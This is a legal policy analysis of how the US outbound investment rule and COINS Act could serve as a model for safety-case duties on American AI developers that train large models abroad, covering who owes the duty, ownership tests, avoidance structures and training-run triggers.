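# Using the Treasury outbound investment rule as a model for safety duties on AI training abroad

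## The 2024 rule and the problem of training abroad

The US outbound investment rule requires American investors to report some investments in Chinese technology companies and bars them from making others. The rule, set out in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), took effect on 2 January 2025 and covers semiconductors, quantum technology and artificial intelligence. Its duties apply to American investors wherever they are, so a US citizen in Singapore has the same duties as a fund in New York.

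That feature makes the 2024 rule a possible model for a law imposing safety duties on American AI developers for the models they train in other countries, though the rule's drafters did not have this use in mind. No published proposal appears to adapt the rule this way, so adapting it is a drafting exercise that has to start from what the rule does now.

### Training runs, computational operations and safety cases

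An AI model begins as a large set of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. During training, software feeds data to the model, measures how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats these steps a huge number of times. A training run is this whole process from start to finish. For the largest models, a run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, for weeks or months. The result is a set of files that the developer can copy to any other country within hours or days.

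Every adjustment during training consists of additions and multiplications. Lawmakers who want to single out large training runs count the total number of these operations (often written FLOP) over the whole run, rather than the number per second. The total is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak operations per second, the share of that peak achieved in practice, and the length of the run in seconds.

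An invented case shows the scale. A Delaware corporation develops large AI models. Its wholly owned subsidiary, organised under the law of a Gulf Arab state, leases 100,000 accelerators of the class of Nvidia's H100 from a local data-centre operator and trains a new model on them for 90 days. No Chinese person owns, finances or takes part in any of it. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak, which is an assumption, the run comes to

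100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 computational operations.

A law could require a safety case for such a run, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. British regulators have long required safety cases from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. For an AI model, the main claim might be that the model, offered to the public behind certain safeguards, gives no material help to someone building a biological weapon. The developer would break this claim into parts (the model fails at the relevant tasks, or the safeguards stop the relevant requests) and attach test results to each part. Unlike a bare test report, a safety case must also explain why the results support the claim, so a reviewer can challenge the reasoning. The argument applies only to the stated setting, so one that relies on safeguards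 would no longer hold if the developer published the weights.

If Congress required a safety case from anyone who trains a model of this size on US soil, the requirement would not cover the Gulf run. The developer might have chosen the Gulf for cheap electricity or local capital rather than to avoid the requirement, but it would add another reason to go. Engineers in California could still direct the run, and the model could serve American customers from the day after training ends.

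If the law places the duty on the Delaware corporation itself, the duty still applies when the developer moves its chips abroad, and the developer can escape it only by changing its legal identity. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, so the drafter must also decide whether the parent is responsible for it. The 2024 rule already has provisions of this kind.

### From an executive order to a statute

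The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) traces efforts in Congress to regulate outbound investment back to 2016, years before the government adopted a rule. A 2018 statute strengthened the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, but lawmakers diluted or dropped its provisions on outbound investment, partly under pressure from business. Later bills ranged from requiring only notification to creating a "reverse CFIUS" that would have reviewed outbound deals one by one.

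The outbound investment rule began with Executive Order 14105 of 9 August 2023, in which President Biden declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) over the development of sensitive technologies by "countries of concern". The order's annex lists one such country, China, together with Hong Kong and Macau. Biden told Treasury to write the regulations. Treasury consulted twice, received 60 comment letters in the first round and over 40 in the second, and published the final text on 15 November 2024 as Part 850 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

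Congress then gave the programme its own statutory basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025, or COINS Act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation. The Act keeps the distinction between deals that investors must report and deals they may not make. It runs for seven years and extends the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to high-performance computing and hypersonic systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. Treasury has 450 days to issue the implementing regulations, as the law firm White & Case notes in *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes*. That period ends on 13 March 2027 if counted from enactment.

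The U.S. Department of the Treasury published its draft of those regulations, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), in the Federal Register on 26 October 2026, with comments due by 7 December 2026. The proposal would create a new Part 851 and, among many other changes, remove the compute thresholds for AI.

The 2024 rule is still in effect (National Law Review, 2026), but commentators disagree about what happens to it next. According to Treasury's summary, the proposal would add applicability dates to Part 850, so that the older text continues to govern conduct from its own period. *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (National Law Review, 2026) describes Part 851 less exactly, as a replacement. A drafter looking for a model in late 2026 therefore has one text in force and one that may still change.

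### One investment, question by question

The first penalty under the programme involved a Chinese fund that belonged to Amidi, LLC, the US parent of the start-up accelerator Plug and Play Tech Center. On 19 April 2025 the fund invested about $92,478 in Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, known as Noematrix, a private Chinese company that develops AI and robotics. Amidi did not notify Treasury. In July 2026 Treasury imposed a penalty of $200,000, more than twice the sum invested, as the National Law Review reports in *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

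The rule defines US persons as US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, entities organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. Amidi meets this definition and its Chinese fund does not, but a US parent must report a deal made by a foreign entity it controls if it would have to report the same deal made by itself.

The deal must also be a covered transaction, and the rule lists six types:

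- buying equity, or an interest that can turn into equity;
- lending on terms that carry equity-like rights, such as a share of profits or a board seat;
- converting a contingent interest into equity;
- acquiring, leasing or developing assets in a country of concern in order to set up a covered business there, or with the knowledge that this will result;
- entering a joint venture, anywhere in the world, with a person of a country of concern;
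- taking a limited partner's stake in a foreign fund that is likely to invest in the Chinese sectors concerned and then does so.

A venture fund that buys shares in a start-up makes the first type of deal. Advice and introductions alone are not covered transactions, as the U.S. Department of the Treasury told a commenter who doubted its legal authority over them.

The target must also be a covered foreign person, which ordinarily means meeting two tests, one of nationality and one of business. A company meets the nationality test if its headquarters, principal place of business or legal seat is in China, or if Chinese persons own at least half of it. It meets the business test if it engages in an activity on the rule's technical lists. A company from a third country can also qualify if it holds a stake in such Chinese firms and they account for more than half of its revenue, income or spending.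 Noematrix is Chinese and develops AI. Treasury did not announce which activity brought the company within the rule, but Legal 500's *Treasury's First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) points to the entry for AI systems intended to control robots, which fits what the company does.

The US person must have known, when investing, the facts that made the transaction a covered one. Knowledge includes having reason to know, and Treasury may infer it if the investor failed to make a reasonable inquiry. An investor in a company whose whole business is AI and robotics would find it hard to claim ignorance.

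A deal that meets all these tests can still fall under an exception. The exceptions include publicly traded securities, limited-partner commitments of up to $2 million, buyouts of every Chinese owner, and certain transactions within a corporate group. Legal 500 notes that the current text has no general minimum value, so Amidi's deal was not exempt just because it was small. The 2026 proposal would not have exempted it either, because the new exception for small notifiable deals stops at $50,000.

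The rule has two tiers, prohibited and notifiable. A deal is prohibited if the target develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 computational operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. It is also prohibited if the target intends its system for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance. Otherwise, the deal is notifiable if the training took more than 10^23 operations, or if the target intends its system for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots. The investor may complete a notifiable deal but must file a notification within 30 days of completion. Noematrix seems to belong in this lower tier. The National Law Review observes that Treasury penalised the failure to file and gave no sign that it regarded the investment itself as banned. If so, Amidi would have avoided paying $200,000 by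 filing the form by about 19 May 2025.

### The investor classifies the deal

Amidi had to work through all these questions without a ruling from Treasury. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Much-Anticipated Proposed Rule On Executive Order* (2024) stressed that, under the draft rule, the US person itself would have to determine whether a deal was prohibited, notifiable or outside the rule. The final rule kept that requirement. Unlike CFIUS, Treasury's outbound programme does not review individual transactions, and an investor who files a notification may receive only an electronic acknowledgement. Investors had asked for more certainty, such as a safe harbour for anyone who completed a fixed list of checks, but Treasury refused and judges each investor's inquiry on all the facts.

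As a partial exception, an investor can ask Treasury to exempt a covered transaction in the national interest, and Treasury then decides on the individual deal. The feedback procedure in the 2026 proposal would fall well short of clearance. Only parties with a direct financial interest in a deal could use it, and only once the deal's material terms were in a binding document. The answer would not bind Treasury or a court.

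Self-classification is cheap for the government and fairly cheap for investors. The U.S. Department of the Treasury estimated that notifications and record-keeping would cost the whole private sector between $3.5 million and $8.3 million a year. The low number of filings shows the weakness of self-classification. Treasury had planned for 318 notifications a year but reports about 100 in the programme's first 21 months, or roughly 57 a year.

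Part of the gap comes from Treasury's estimate, which tripled a yearly average of 106 deals from a commercial database to allow for missing data. But the filings are well below even 106 a year. Investors may have left these sectors, made deals that the rule does not cover, or, like Amidi, failed to file. The published totals do not distinguish between these explanations. A drafter who copies self-classification into a safety law should expect the same problem, because a regulator who receives no notices from abroad cannot tell whether developers are training no models there or failing to report them.

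### Holding back a rival and governing one's own developers

The 2024 rule is meant to keep American money, and the help that comes with it, away from a rival's military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities. Treasury gives the help as much weight as the money. A well-known American investor brings standing, management advice, contacts with other investors and skilled staff, and easier access to further finance. A Chinese AI company could find these harder to replace than the cash. Mondaq's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026) records that the officials who announced the Amidi penalty spoke in the same terms, describing a tool for dealing with the advance of key technologies in countries of concern and preserving American technological leadership.

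The rule does not depend on safety in the engineering sense. It prohibits US investment in a Chinese company whose training passes 10^25 operations, whether the company tests its models with great care or not at all. Treasury does not need to know how the models behave, because the prohibition only has to stop the deal.

A safety duty on American developers addresses a different hazard, the model that the US person itself builds, whether in China, the Gulf or an allied country. The lawmaker presumably wants the training run to go ahead with precautions, so a ban would defeat the purpose and a filing requirement would achieve only part of it. The developer has to test the model, secure the weights and write the safety case. Whoever receives the safety case then has to judge whether its argument holds, which Treasury's investment staff have never had to do.

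The notification tier is a closer model for a safety law. Treasury uses it to learn how many deals occur, of what kind and in which technologies, and to adjust policy accordingly. A government could similarly use a reporting duty to learn which large models its companies are training abroad, even before anyone agrees on what counts as acceptably safe.

The 2024 rule does not cover the hypothetical Gulf training run. The Delaware parent is a US person, but the lease is not a covered transaction, because the rule's entry on leasing applies only to assets in a country of concern and no covered foreign person is involved. The parent could not lawfully buy a stake in a private Chinese company that had trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, thirty times the prohibition threshold, but it can have its own subsidiary train a model of that size in the Gulf without notifying Treasury.

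## Deciding who owes the duty: developers, their foreign subsidiaries and the people who direct a run

In the Gulf training run, the Delaware parent pays, the Gulf subsidiary leases the chips, an executive approves the budget and engineers keep the software running. A safety law has to specify which of them must produce the safety case. The 2024 rule binds US persons directly, makes US parents answerable for the foreign companies they control, and restricts Americans who make decisions for foreign companies. A drafter can adapt each of these provisions to AI training.

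### The developer as a US person

If the Delaware corporation leased the accelerators itself and ran the job from a Gulf branch, the rule's definition of a US person (section 850.229) would be enough to make the duty apply, because a branch is an office of the company and has no separate legal personality.

The definition also covers "any person in the United States". In the text that the U.S. Department of the Treasury adopted, a person can be an entity, and an entity can be a branch. On a plain reading, the San Francisco office of a foreign AI company is therefore a US person, even though the company is not. If that office trains a model on chips in Norway, a safety law with the same definition would cover the run.

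An investment usually has an identifiable investor, but a training run may involve hundreds of US persons. A law that placed the duty on every US person involved would require each engineer to write a safety case. The drafter therefore needs a narrower term, "developer", which could mean the person who decides on a run and either carries it out or has someone else do so. A company that hires a contractor to train its model would still be the developer, but a data-centre operator that rents out chips without choosing the data or the model's design would not.

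The 2026 proposal would define "develop" more broadly, to include work through affiliates as well as high-level oversight, direction and strategic planning, so a holding company that directs an affiliate's AI work could itself count as a developer (National Law Review, 2026). Treasury would apply this definition to the companies that receive American investment. A safety law could apply it to American groups instead. The Delaware parent would then be a developer in its own right if its managers planned the Gulf run, whatever its shareholding. But a regulator would need internal documents to prove who planned a run, and can establish a shareholding much more easily, so the safety law should keep an ownership test as well.

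### The US parent and its foreign subsidiary

The Gulf subsidiary is not a US person, because it is a foreign company operating abroad. The rule reaches such companies through their owners. A controlled foreign entity is a non-US entity with a US person as its parent, and under section 850.219 a person is a parent if it meets any one of these tests:

- it holds, directly or indirectly, more than 50 per cent of the votes in the entity or of the voting power of its board;
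- it is the entity's general partner, managing member or equivalent;
- it is the investment adviser to the entity, where the entity is a pooled investment fund.

The investment-adviser test suits the financial sector. Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) reports that Treasury would keep it and is considering whether to add certain sub-advisers. A safety law could apply the test only to advisers who also vote the fund's shares in an AI developer, since advice on a portfolio gives no control over a training run.

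An individual can be a parent, and so can a company in the middle of a chain. Some technology founders hold shares with extra votes. A founder who is a US citizen and holds 55 per cent of the votes in the Delaware corporation would be its parent and, through it, the parent of the Gulf subsidiary. A safety law should let one filing satisfy the duty for the whole group. Otherwise, the founder and each US holding company would owe separate safety cases for the same run.

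A US parent must file a notification when a foreign entity it controls makes a notifiable deal, which is the duty that Amidi failed to meet (section 850.402). If the entity's deal would be prohibited for a US person, the parent must take "all reasonable steps" to prohibit and prevent it (section 850.302). The 2026 proposal keeps that wording, according to the National Law Review. Treasury judges those steps on all the facts and may consider five factors listed in the rule. The right-hand column below shows how a safety law could adapt them.

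| Factor in the 2024 rule | Possible counterpart for training |
|---|---|
| Compliance agreements between the parent and the foreign entity | An agreement that no large run starts before the parent has approved the safety case |
| Governance or shareholder rights, and their use | A parental veto over computing budgets, with a record of each decision |
| Periodic training and internal reporting | A report to the parent before the subsidiary leases chips |
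| Documented internal controls | A limit in the scheduling software on the size of job that staff can start without approval |
| Documented testing or auditing | A regular comparison of chip invoices and computer logs with the runs reported |

A foreign subsidiary can buy $92,000 of shares before anyone at headquarters hears of it. But a 90-day run on 100,000 accelerators needs money, code and staff, much of which would normally come from the parent, so a parent's claim that it could not stop the run will seldom be convincing. A safety law can therefore require the parent of a wholly owned subsidiary to ensure that the safety case exists, not just to take reasonable steps. Where other shareholders hold a substantial part of the votes, the parent may be unable to guarantee this, and the reasonable-steps standard fits better.

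Mondaq's *Treasury Releases Text Of Proposed Rule To Regulate Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2024) observed that the draft of the 2024 rule would directly regulate only the US person, even when its controlled foreign entity made the deal. The final rule keeps this design, and the U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* describes the steps concerning controlled foreign entities as obligations of US persons.

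This choice avoids much legal conflict. The US government can serve papers on a Delaware corporation and collect a fine from its American assets, but a Gulf company must follow Gulf law, which a US order may contradict. The US embargo on Cuba directly binds the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and Canada and the European Union responded by passing laws that forbid their companies to comply with parts of it. Treasury could penalise Amidi without issuing any order against its Chinese fund.

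The same choice leaves gaps. If a parent takes all reasonable steps and its subsidiary makes a prohibited deal anyway, the parent has met its duty and the subsidiary had none. A regulator may also need logs and witnesses in another country, and it can obtain them through the parent only if the parent has a right to them. The compliance agreement should therefore give the parent access to the subsidiary's training records.

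It is less clear how far a parent is responsible for what it did not know. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) takes the Amidi penalty as a sign that parents will be held responsible for their subsidiaries' investments even if they neither authorised nor knew of them. That is a law firm's inference from a short announcement. According to Dechert, the 2026 proposal would clarify that the controlled foreign entity's own knowledge is relevant to the duty to notify. Safety duties on AI training abroad need their own standard for what a parent must know about a training run.

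The rule applies to the facts on the date an investment is completed, but ownership can also change during a training run. If the Delaware corporation sold 60 per cent of the Gulf subsidiary on day 80 of a 90-day run, the subsidiary would have no US parent when training ended. A safety law could cover this case by applying the duty to anyone who was a parent at any time between the start of the run and the first release of the model.

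### The person who directs a run

Section 850.303 applies to Americans who help run foreign companies, even those with no American owner. It prohibits a US person from knowingly directing a deal by a non-US person that would be prohibited for a US person. Someone directs a deal if they have authority to make the foreign company's decisions or participate substantially in them, alone or as part of a group, and use that authority to direct, order, decide upon or approve the deal. Officers, directors and others with executive responsibilities have such authority. For example, an American on the investment committee of a Singapore fund cannot vote for a purchase that the rule prohibits for US persons, even if all the money comes from Asia.

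The committee member can avoid liability by recusing herself. Besides abstaining from the vote, she must stay out of the rest of the formal decision process and make no recommendation. She may not review, edit, comment on, approve or sign the transaction documents, or negotiate with the target company.

The COINS Act and the 2026 proposal extend this provision. The statute covers knowingly directing certain prohibited or notifiable transactions by foreign persons, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 Updates* (2026) presumes this means that directing prohibited deals is banned and directing notifiable ones must be reported to Treasury. Sidley adds that the statute leaves out limited-partner investments in foreign funds, which the current ban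 includes. Under the proposal, directing a transaction would itself be a type of covered transaction, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026). Dechert expects that US decision-makers at foreign funds and companies would have to assess whether a deal must be notified as well as whether it is prohibited.

The extension to notifiable deals is more useful for a safety law than the original ban. If Treasury adopts it, an American executive may have to report a foreign employer's investment to the US government, even if the executive owns no part of the company. That would be a close precedent for a duty to report a foreign employer's training run.

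Suppose an American citizen is chief executive of a French-owned laboratory in Paris that plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. Neither the laboratory nor any of its owners is a US person, but the chief executive is. Because she has authority over the run, a provision modelled on section 850.303 would apply to her when she approves the run.

Recusal would work badly for an American chief executive. The investment rule is meant to deny foreign companies an American's judgement and contacts, and recusal from a prohibited investment does that. But if she recused herself from a training run, it could go ahead without the only person who had a duty to make it safer. Recusal would also be hard to carry out, because a run's managers decide over many weeks which data to use, whether to restart after a fault and when to stop. A chief executive could hardly do her job without taking part in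 any of these decisions.

A safety law should therefore not let executives avoid the duty by recusing themselves, but it should require less of them than of a company. The law could require the chief executive to notify the US government of the run and to refuse her approval until the laboratory has prepared a safety case. She would not have to write the safety case herself or guarantee its conclusions. The law could still allow recusal for an American board member who has no executive role.

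An American engineer who writes training code at the same laboratory but approves nothing would owe no duty. She has no authority in the sense of section 850.303, and she could not produce a safety case if her employer refused to run the tests.

The head of the training team is a harder case, because he may decide how large the run will be without being an officer of the company. "Executive responsibilities" is too vague a test for him. A clearer test would be whether a person has the power to start the run, end it or change its planned size. The power to interrupt a run because of a technical fault should not count, since an engineer on the night shift may well have it.

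### Where to draw the line

The law should place duties only on those who can carry them out. Developers that are US persons and the US parents of foreign developers should therefore owe the full duty. Americans who direct a run at a foreign developer without a US parent should owe the smaller duty of notifying and withholding approval. Engineers without authority, minority shareholders without control and suppliers should owe no duty.

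One argument for including engineers is that they often know more about a run than the board does, and there are many more of them, so a government that wanted early news of foreign training would learn more from a duty on all American staff. Another is that a test based on authority encourages laboratories to give Americans advisory titles while still following their instructions.

US export controls have already taken the wider approach. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for US persons who support the production of advanced chips in China, and American staff stopped work at several Chinese chip companies. That result suited a policy of slowing China's chip industry, but a safety law with the same effect would remove American engineers from foreign laboratories without making any run safer. Letting engineers report voluntarily through a protected channel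 would obtain some of the same information with less disruption.

The case for a narrower line is stronger. If the chief executive in Paris filed a notice, she would disclose her employer's plans to a foreign government, perhaps in breach of her contract or her duties under French company law. Foreign laboratories might stop appointing Americans. A duty on citizens for their work abroad also raises constitutional questions that a duty on Delaware corporations largely avoids. A legislature that wanted little opposition to the law could start by covering only companies.

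The provision on individuals is still worth keeping, mainly to guard against restructuring. Without it, a US group could transfer its laboratory to foreign owners on paper, leave the same Americans in charge and owe no safety duty. The provision is more valuable if groups can easily avoid the ownership tests.

### An ownership chain in numbers

Large groups often hold their foreign businesses through intermediate companies. Section 850.206 of the rule sets out how to count votes along such a chain. If one company is the parent of another, all the votes the second company holds further down the chain count as the parent's. If the first company holds 50 per cent or less of the second, only a proportionate share of those votes counts. The rule then adds direct and indirect holdings together.

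For example, a Delaware company might own part of an Irish holding company that has 40 per cent of the votes in a Gulf laboratory. The Delaware company might also hold some of the laboratory's votes directly, with unrelated foreign investors holding the rest.

| Delaware company's votes in the Irish company | Indirect votes in the laboratory | Direct votes in the laboratory | Total | Is the Delaware company a parent of the laboratory? |
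|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 15% | 55% | Yes |
| 60% | 40% | 10% | 50% | No |
| 50% | 50% × 40% = 20% | 15% | 35% | No |

In the top row, the Delaware company is the Irish company's parent, so all 40 points count and the total passes 50 per cent. In the middle row, the total is exactly 50 per cent, which is not enough. In the bottom row, the Delaware company has sold ten points of its holding in the Irish company and is no longer its parent, so only half of the 40 points count.

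If profits are divided in proportion to votes, that last sale reduces the Delaware company's share of the laboratory's profits only from 39 to 35 per cent. But it reduces the votes that the rule attributes to the company from 55 to 35 per cent, which ends the company's responsibility for the laboratory. Companies can use the calculation to predict whether they will be responsible, but they can also use it to work out exactly how much to sell to avoid responsibility.

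The separate test for the board limits this problem. If the Delaware company could appoint three of the laboratory's five directors, each with one vote, it would hold 60 per cent of the board's voting power and remain a parent in all three rows. But the two kinds of voting power cannot be added together under the rule, so a company with 45 per cent of the shareholder votes and 45 per cent of the board votes is not a parent.

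### Avoidance through an equal joint venture

Suppose the Delaware developer sets up the Gulf laboratory as a joint venture with a local state fund, and each side has half the votes and half the board. Neither side holds more than 50 per cent, so the laboratory has no parent under the voting tests. The Delaware developer therefore has no duty to file for the laboratory or restrain it.

The rule treats a company as Chinese if Chinese owners hold at least half of it, but as American-controlled only if an American parent holds more than half. An equal venture between an American and a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese but not as American-controlled. An equal venture between an American and a Gulf company meets neither definition.

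Parts of the rule would still apply to some 50-50 ventures. If the venture is a partnership, an American general partner is its parent regardless of its share of the votes. A provision on directing runs would also cover American directors who approve one, since it includes authority held as part of a group.

The rule's evasion clause, section 850.604, is a limited model for a safety law. It forbids actions that evade or avoid the rule's prohibitions but does not mention its filing duties. A safety law would consist largely of duties to act, so its evasion clause would have to name them. Even then, a regulator would struggle to show that an equally owned joint venture was formed to evade the law, because it may have sound commercial reasons, such as the partner's land and electricity. Dechert says the 2026 proposal addresses structures that obscure a US person's role, which may give drafters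 better wording.

A simple correction is to lower the test from "more than 50 per cent" to "at least 50 per cent". The partners could respond by splitting the votes 49 to 51, so the law also needs a test of control by contract. The 2026 proposal has such a test for foreign targets. According to the National Law Review, it would cover certain entities whose management or policies are subject to direction or control through contracts or other arrangements. For a training venture, evidence of control would include a right to set the training plan, a veto over the computing budget and the power to withdraw the code on which the run depends. An American company with 49 per cent of the votes and these rights would owe the full duty, but a company that only licensed its software and received dividends would not.

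### Avoidance by moving the parent company abroad

A developer could instead try to avoid being a US person by putting itself under a foreign parent. It would set up a company in Singapore, and its shareholders would exchange their Delaware shares for shares in the Singapore company, which would then own the Delaware corporation. Owning a US company does not make the foreign parent a US person, as Mondaq noted of the 2024 draft.

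This exchange alone doesn't change the position of the Gulf run, because the Delaware corporation is still the Gulf subsidiary's parent. The group also has to transfer the subsidiary to the Singapore company, which makes the Delaware and Gulf companies sister companies. After that, the Gulf subsidiary has no US parent, unless an American founder holds more than half the votes in the Singapore company.

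The managers may still work in California, in which case they are US persons and would owe the smaller duty of people who direct a run. The group would have replaced a full safety duty with a notification and a conditional approval by changing its corporate papers.

The 2024 rule contains a remedy in its test of principal place of business, although it uses the test only to identify Chinese companies. A company's principal place of business is the main location from which management directs, controls or coordinates its activities. If a safety law applied this test to the United States, a Singapore company managed from California would be an American developer.

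The 2026 proposal would widen "principal place of business" to include the place where a company's main business activities occur, and would allow a company to have more than one. That goes too far for a safety law, and the 2024 definition is the better one to copy. Under the proposed version, a European developer with most of its business in the United States could become an American developer for every run it carries out in Europe, and would then owe duties to two governments for the same model.

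US tax law offers a model for an additional safeguard. Since 2004, it has treated a foreign company that takes over an American one as American for tax purposes, broadly if the American company's former shareholders end up with at least 80 per cent of the new parent and the group does little real business in the country where that parent is incorporated. A similar provision would keep the safety duty in place after a share exchange like the one in Singapore, even if a few senior managers moved there.

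To escape these tests, the group would have to build a real business abroad and move its management there. Any managers who are US citizens would still owe the duty that applies to people who direct a run. The laboratory would become a foreign project with no US person in charge only if non-Americans outside the United States took over the decisions.

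## Choosing the event that triggers the duty: from an investment to a training run

A safety law that names the developer and its US parent as the responsible parties must also specify what event triggers the duty. Under the 2024 rule, that event is a transaction, which has parties, a price and a date. Section 850.204 sets the date as the earliest day on which any interest, asset or right passes to the US person. A training run lasts for weeks or months, its plan may change during the run, and it may involve nobody outside the developer's own group. A drafter therefore has to rewrite the trigger more than any other part of the rule.

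### Investments that resemble a training project

Four of the six types of covered transaction are investments in another company, through shares, equity-like debt or a fund. The U.S. Department of the Treasury drafted them so that investors could not avoid the rule by changing the form of financing. A loan secured on the shares of a Chinese AI company is not a covered transaction, but taking possession of those shares after a default usually is. An investor who buys a convertible note and later converts it must assess both the purchase and the conversion. Treasury considered covering only the purchase, but included the conversion so that it could see how often such interests become equity.

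A developer that pays for its own model does none of these things. Greenfield investment, the type that covers acquiring or leasing assets for a new business in a country of concern, comes much closer to what such a developer does. Suppose the Delaware corporation leased a data centre in Shanghai and set up a Chinese subsidiary to train its model there. The lease would be a covered transaction, and training with 3 × 10^26 operations would make it a prohibited one. The 2024 rule can therefore already forbid an American company's own training run, but only in China.

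The joint venture is the other transaction type that comes close to a training-run trigger, because the rule applies even if the venture only plans to engage in a listed activity. If the Delaware corporation formed a venture in the Gulf with a Chinese partner to train a large model, the rule would apply before training began. It would not apply if the partner were from the Gulf.

The other ordinary ways of paying for training abroad also fall outside the rule:

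- Leasing chips counts only in a country of concern. Even there, a US company that rented computing time and trained the model itself might escape, because the Chinese data-centre operator would not be developing an AI system.
- Wages buy labour, which is not on the list of transactions. The Gulf subsidiary could hire Chinese engineers to work in the Gulf without making a covered transaction.
- A parent that puts capital into its Gulf subsidiary in return for shares does acquire equity, but in a company that is not a covered foreign person.

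The COINS Act keeps this pattern. It uses the term "covered national security transactions", but Covington's *FY26 NDAA outbound investment provisions overview* (2025) describes the Act's definition as essentially identical to the one in the 2024 rule.

### What the exceptions offer a safety law

Most of the rule's exceptions, such as the one for publicly traded securities, protect passive investors, usually on condition that they get no more than standard minority shareholder rights. Even a limited partner with more than $2 million in a fund can qualify if the fund promises by contract not to use the money for a covered deal. Dechert expects the 2026 proposal to keep most of these exceptions. A safety law triggered by training would not need them, because passive shareholders do not train models.

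Copying the exception for transactions within a corporate group into a safety law would do harm, because the central case for such a law is a parent supporting its own subsidiary's training. The exception lets a US parent support a foreign subsidiary's operations if those operations are not on the technical lists, or if the subsidiary was already engaged in them before 2 January 2025.

Three other provisions are more useful. The rule exempts investments made under binding commitments that predate the 2023 executive order, and a safety law will need similar terms for training runs already under way when it takes effect. Treasury may also exempt certain transactions involving a third country whose own measures against the same risk are adequate. The proposed $50,000 exception for small deals would add together an investor's transactions over the preceding 12 months, according to Kelley Drye's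 *Treasury Proposes Expanded Rule On U.S. Outbound Investment* (2026). This stops an investor from splitting a large deal into small ones, and the same reasoning supports adding together the stages of a model's training under a safety law.

### "AI system" and "develop"

The rule's definition of an AI system has two parts. The first covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. The second covers any software, hardware or tool that operates wholly or partly by using such a system. A spam filter fits the first part, and an accounting package that sends questions to a language model fits the second. The definition excludes very little, and the rule uses its tests of intended use and computation to identify the systems that matter.

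The rule defines "develop" as engaging in any stage before serial production, such as design, substantive modification, design research, or the assembly and testing of prototypes. This wording closely follows the definition in US export controls, which officials wrote with physical goods in mind. A factory moves from prototypes to serial production at an identifiable point, but AI development has no clear end, because a developer can copy a finished model in minutes and may keep changing it for years after release. The beginning is also unclear, since a researcher who sketches a new model on a whiteboard is arguably doing design research.

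Two notes in the rule narrow the term. A company that builds an application on somebody else's model develops an AI system only if it designs or substantively modifies that model. A company that customises or fine-tunes a third party's model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use is not covered on that ground alone. (Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of data.) This exception does not apply if the internal use is military, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or if it involves digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots.

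The carve-out makes sense for an investment rule, which doesn't need to stop Americans from investing in a Chinese bank that has adapted a chatbot for its staff. It would be dangerous in a safety law, because an AI developer might use its strongest model internally for months before selling access to it, and during that time the model could be stolen or could cause damage inside the company's own systems. It would be better to exempt small users based on how much further training they do than on what the training is for.

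The 2026 proposal, by contrast, would rename AI systems "super intelligence" systems and flatly prohibit transactions involving them (A&O Shearman, *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program*, 2026). It would also drop the carve-outs based on computation and end use (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Treasury Department Releases Proposed Rule Significantly Expanding US Outbound Investment Restrictions*, 2026). Dechert reads the new category as covering more than the most advanced models, despite its name.

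Treasury can use such a wide definition because the nationality test still limits the rule to companies with ties to a country of concern. A safety law has no such limit, so if it borrowed the proposed definition, an American retailer that trained a small sales-forecasting model in Dublin might have to write a safety case. A drafter should keep the 2024 text's threshold for training compute, even if Treasury abandons it.

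### The Manus inquiry

Both definitions soon came up in a real case. Manus is an AI agent, a program that uses language models to carry out multi-step tasks such as research projects or building websites. It appeared in March 2025, and a month later its parent company, Butterfly Effect, raised $75 million in a round led by the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported on 9 May, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Treasury had sent Benchmark an inquiry essentially asking whether the new restrictions covered the investment and, if not, why not. Other American technology investors had already publicly criticized the deal.

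Benchmark had not notified Treasury. Several US law firms had advised it that Manus was a "wrapper", a company that builds products on existing models, here those of Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others. The lawyers also argued that Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, was not Chinese. It was incorporated in the Cayman Islands, had staff in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and kept its data outside China on servers run by Western companies. Mondaq's *Treasury's Latest Moves* identified the same two issues and noted that such questions can be hard to answer in many transactions.

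The rule's note on applications supports the wrapper argument only up to a point. Semafor reported that Manus fine-tuned some of the models it used. The fine-tuning was for a commercial product, so the carve-out for internal use was not available. It would bring Manus under the rule only if it was a "substantive modification", which the rule does not define, and if Manus also met a test of intended use or computation. The definition does not say whether the operations used by the original developer count towards the computation total.

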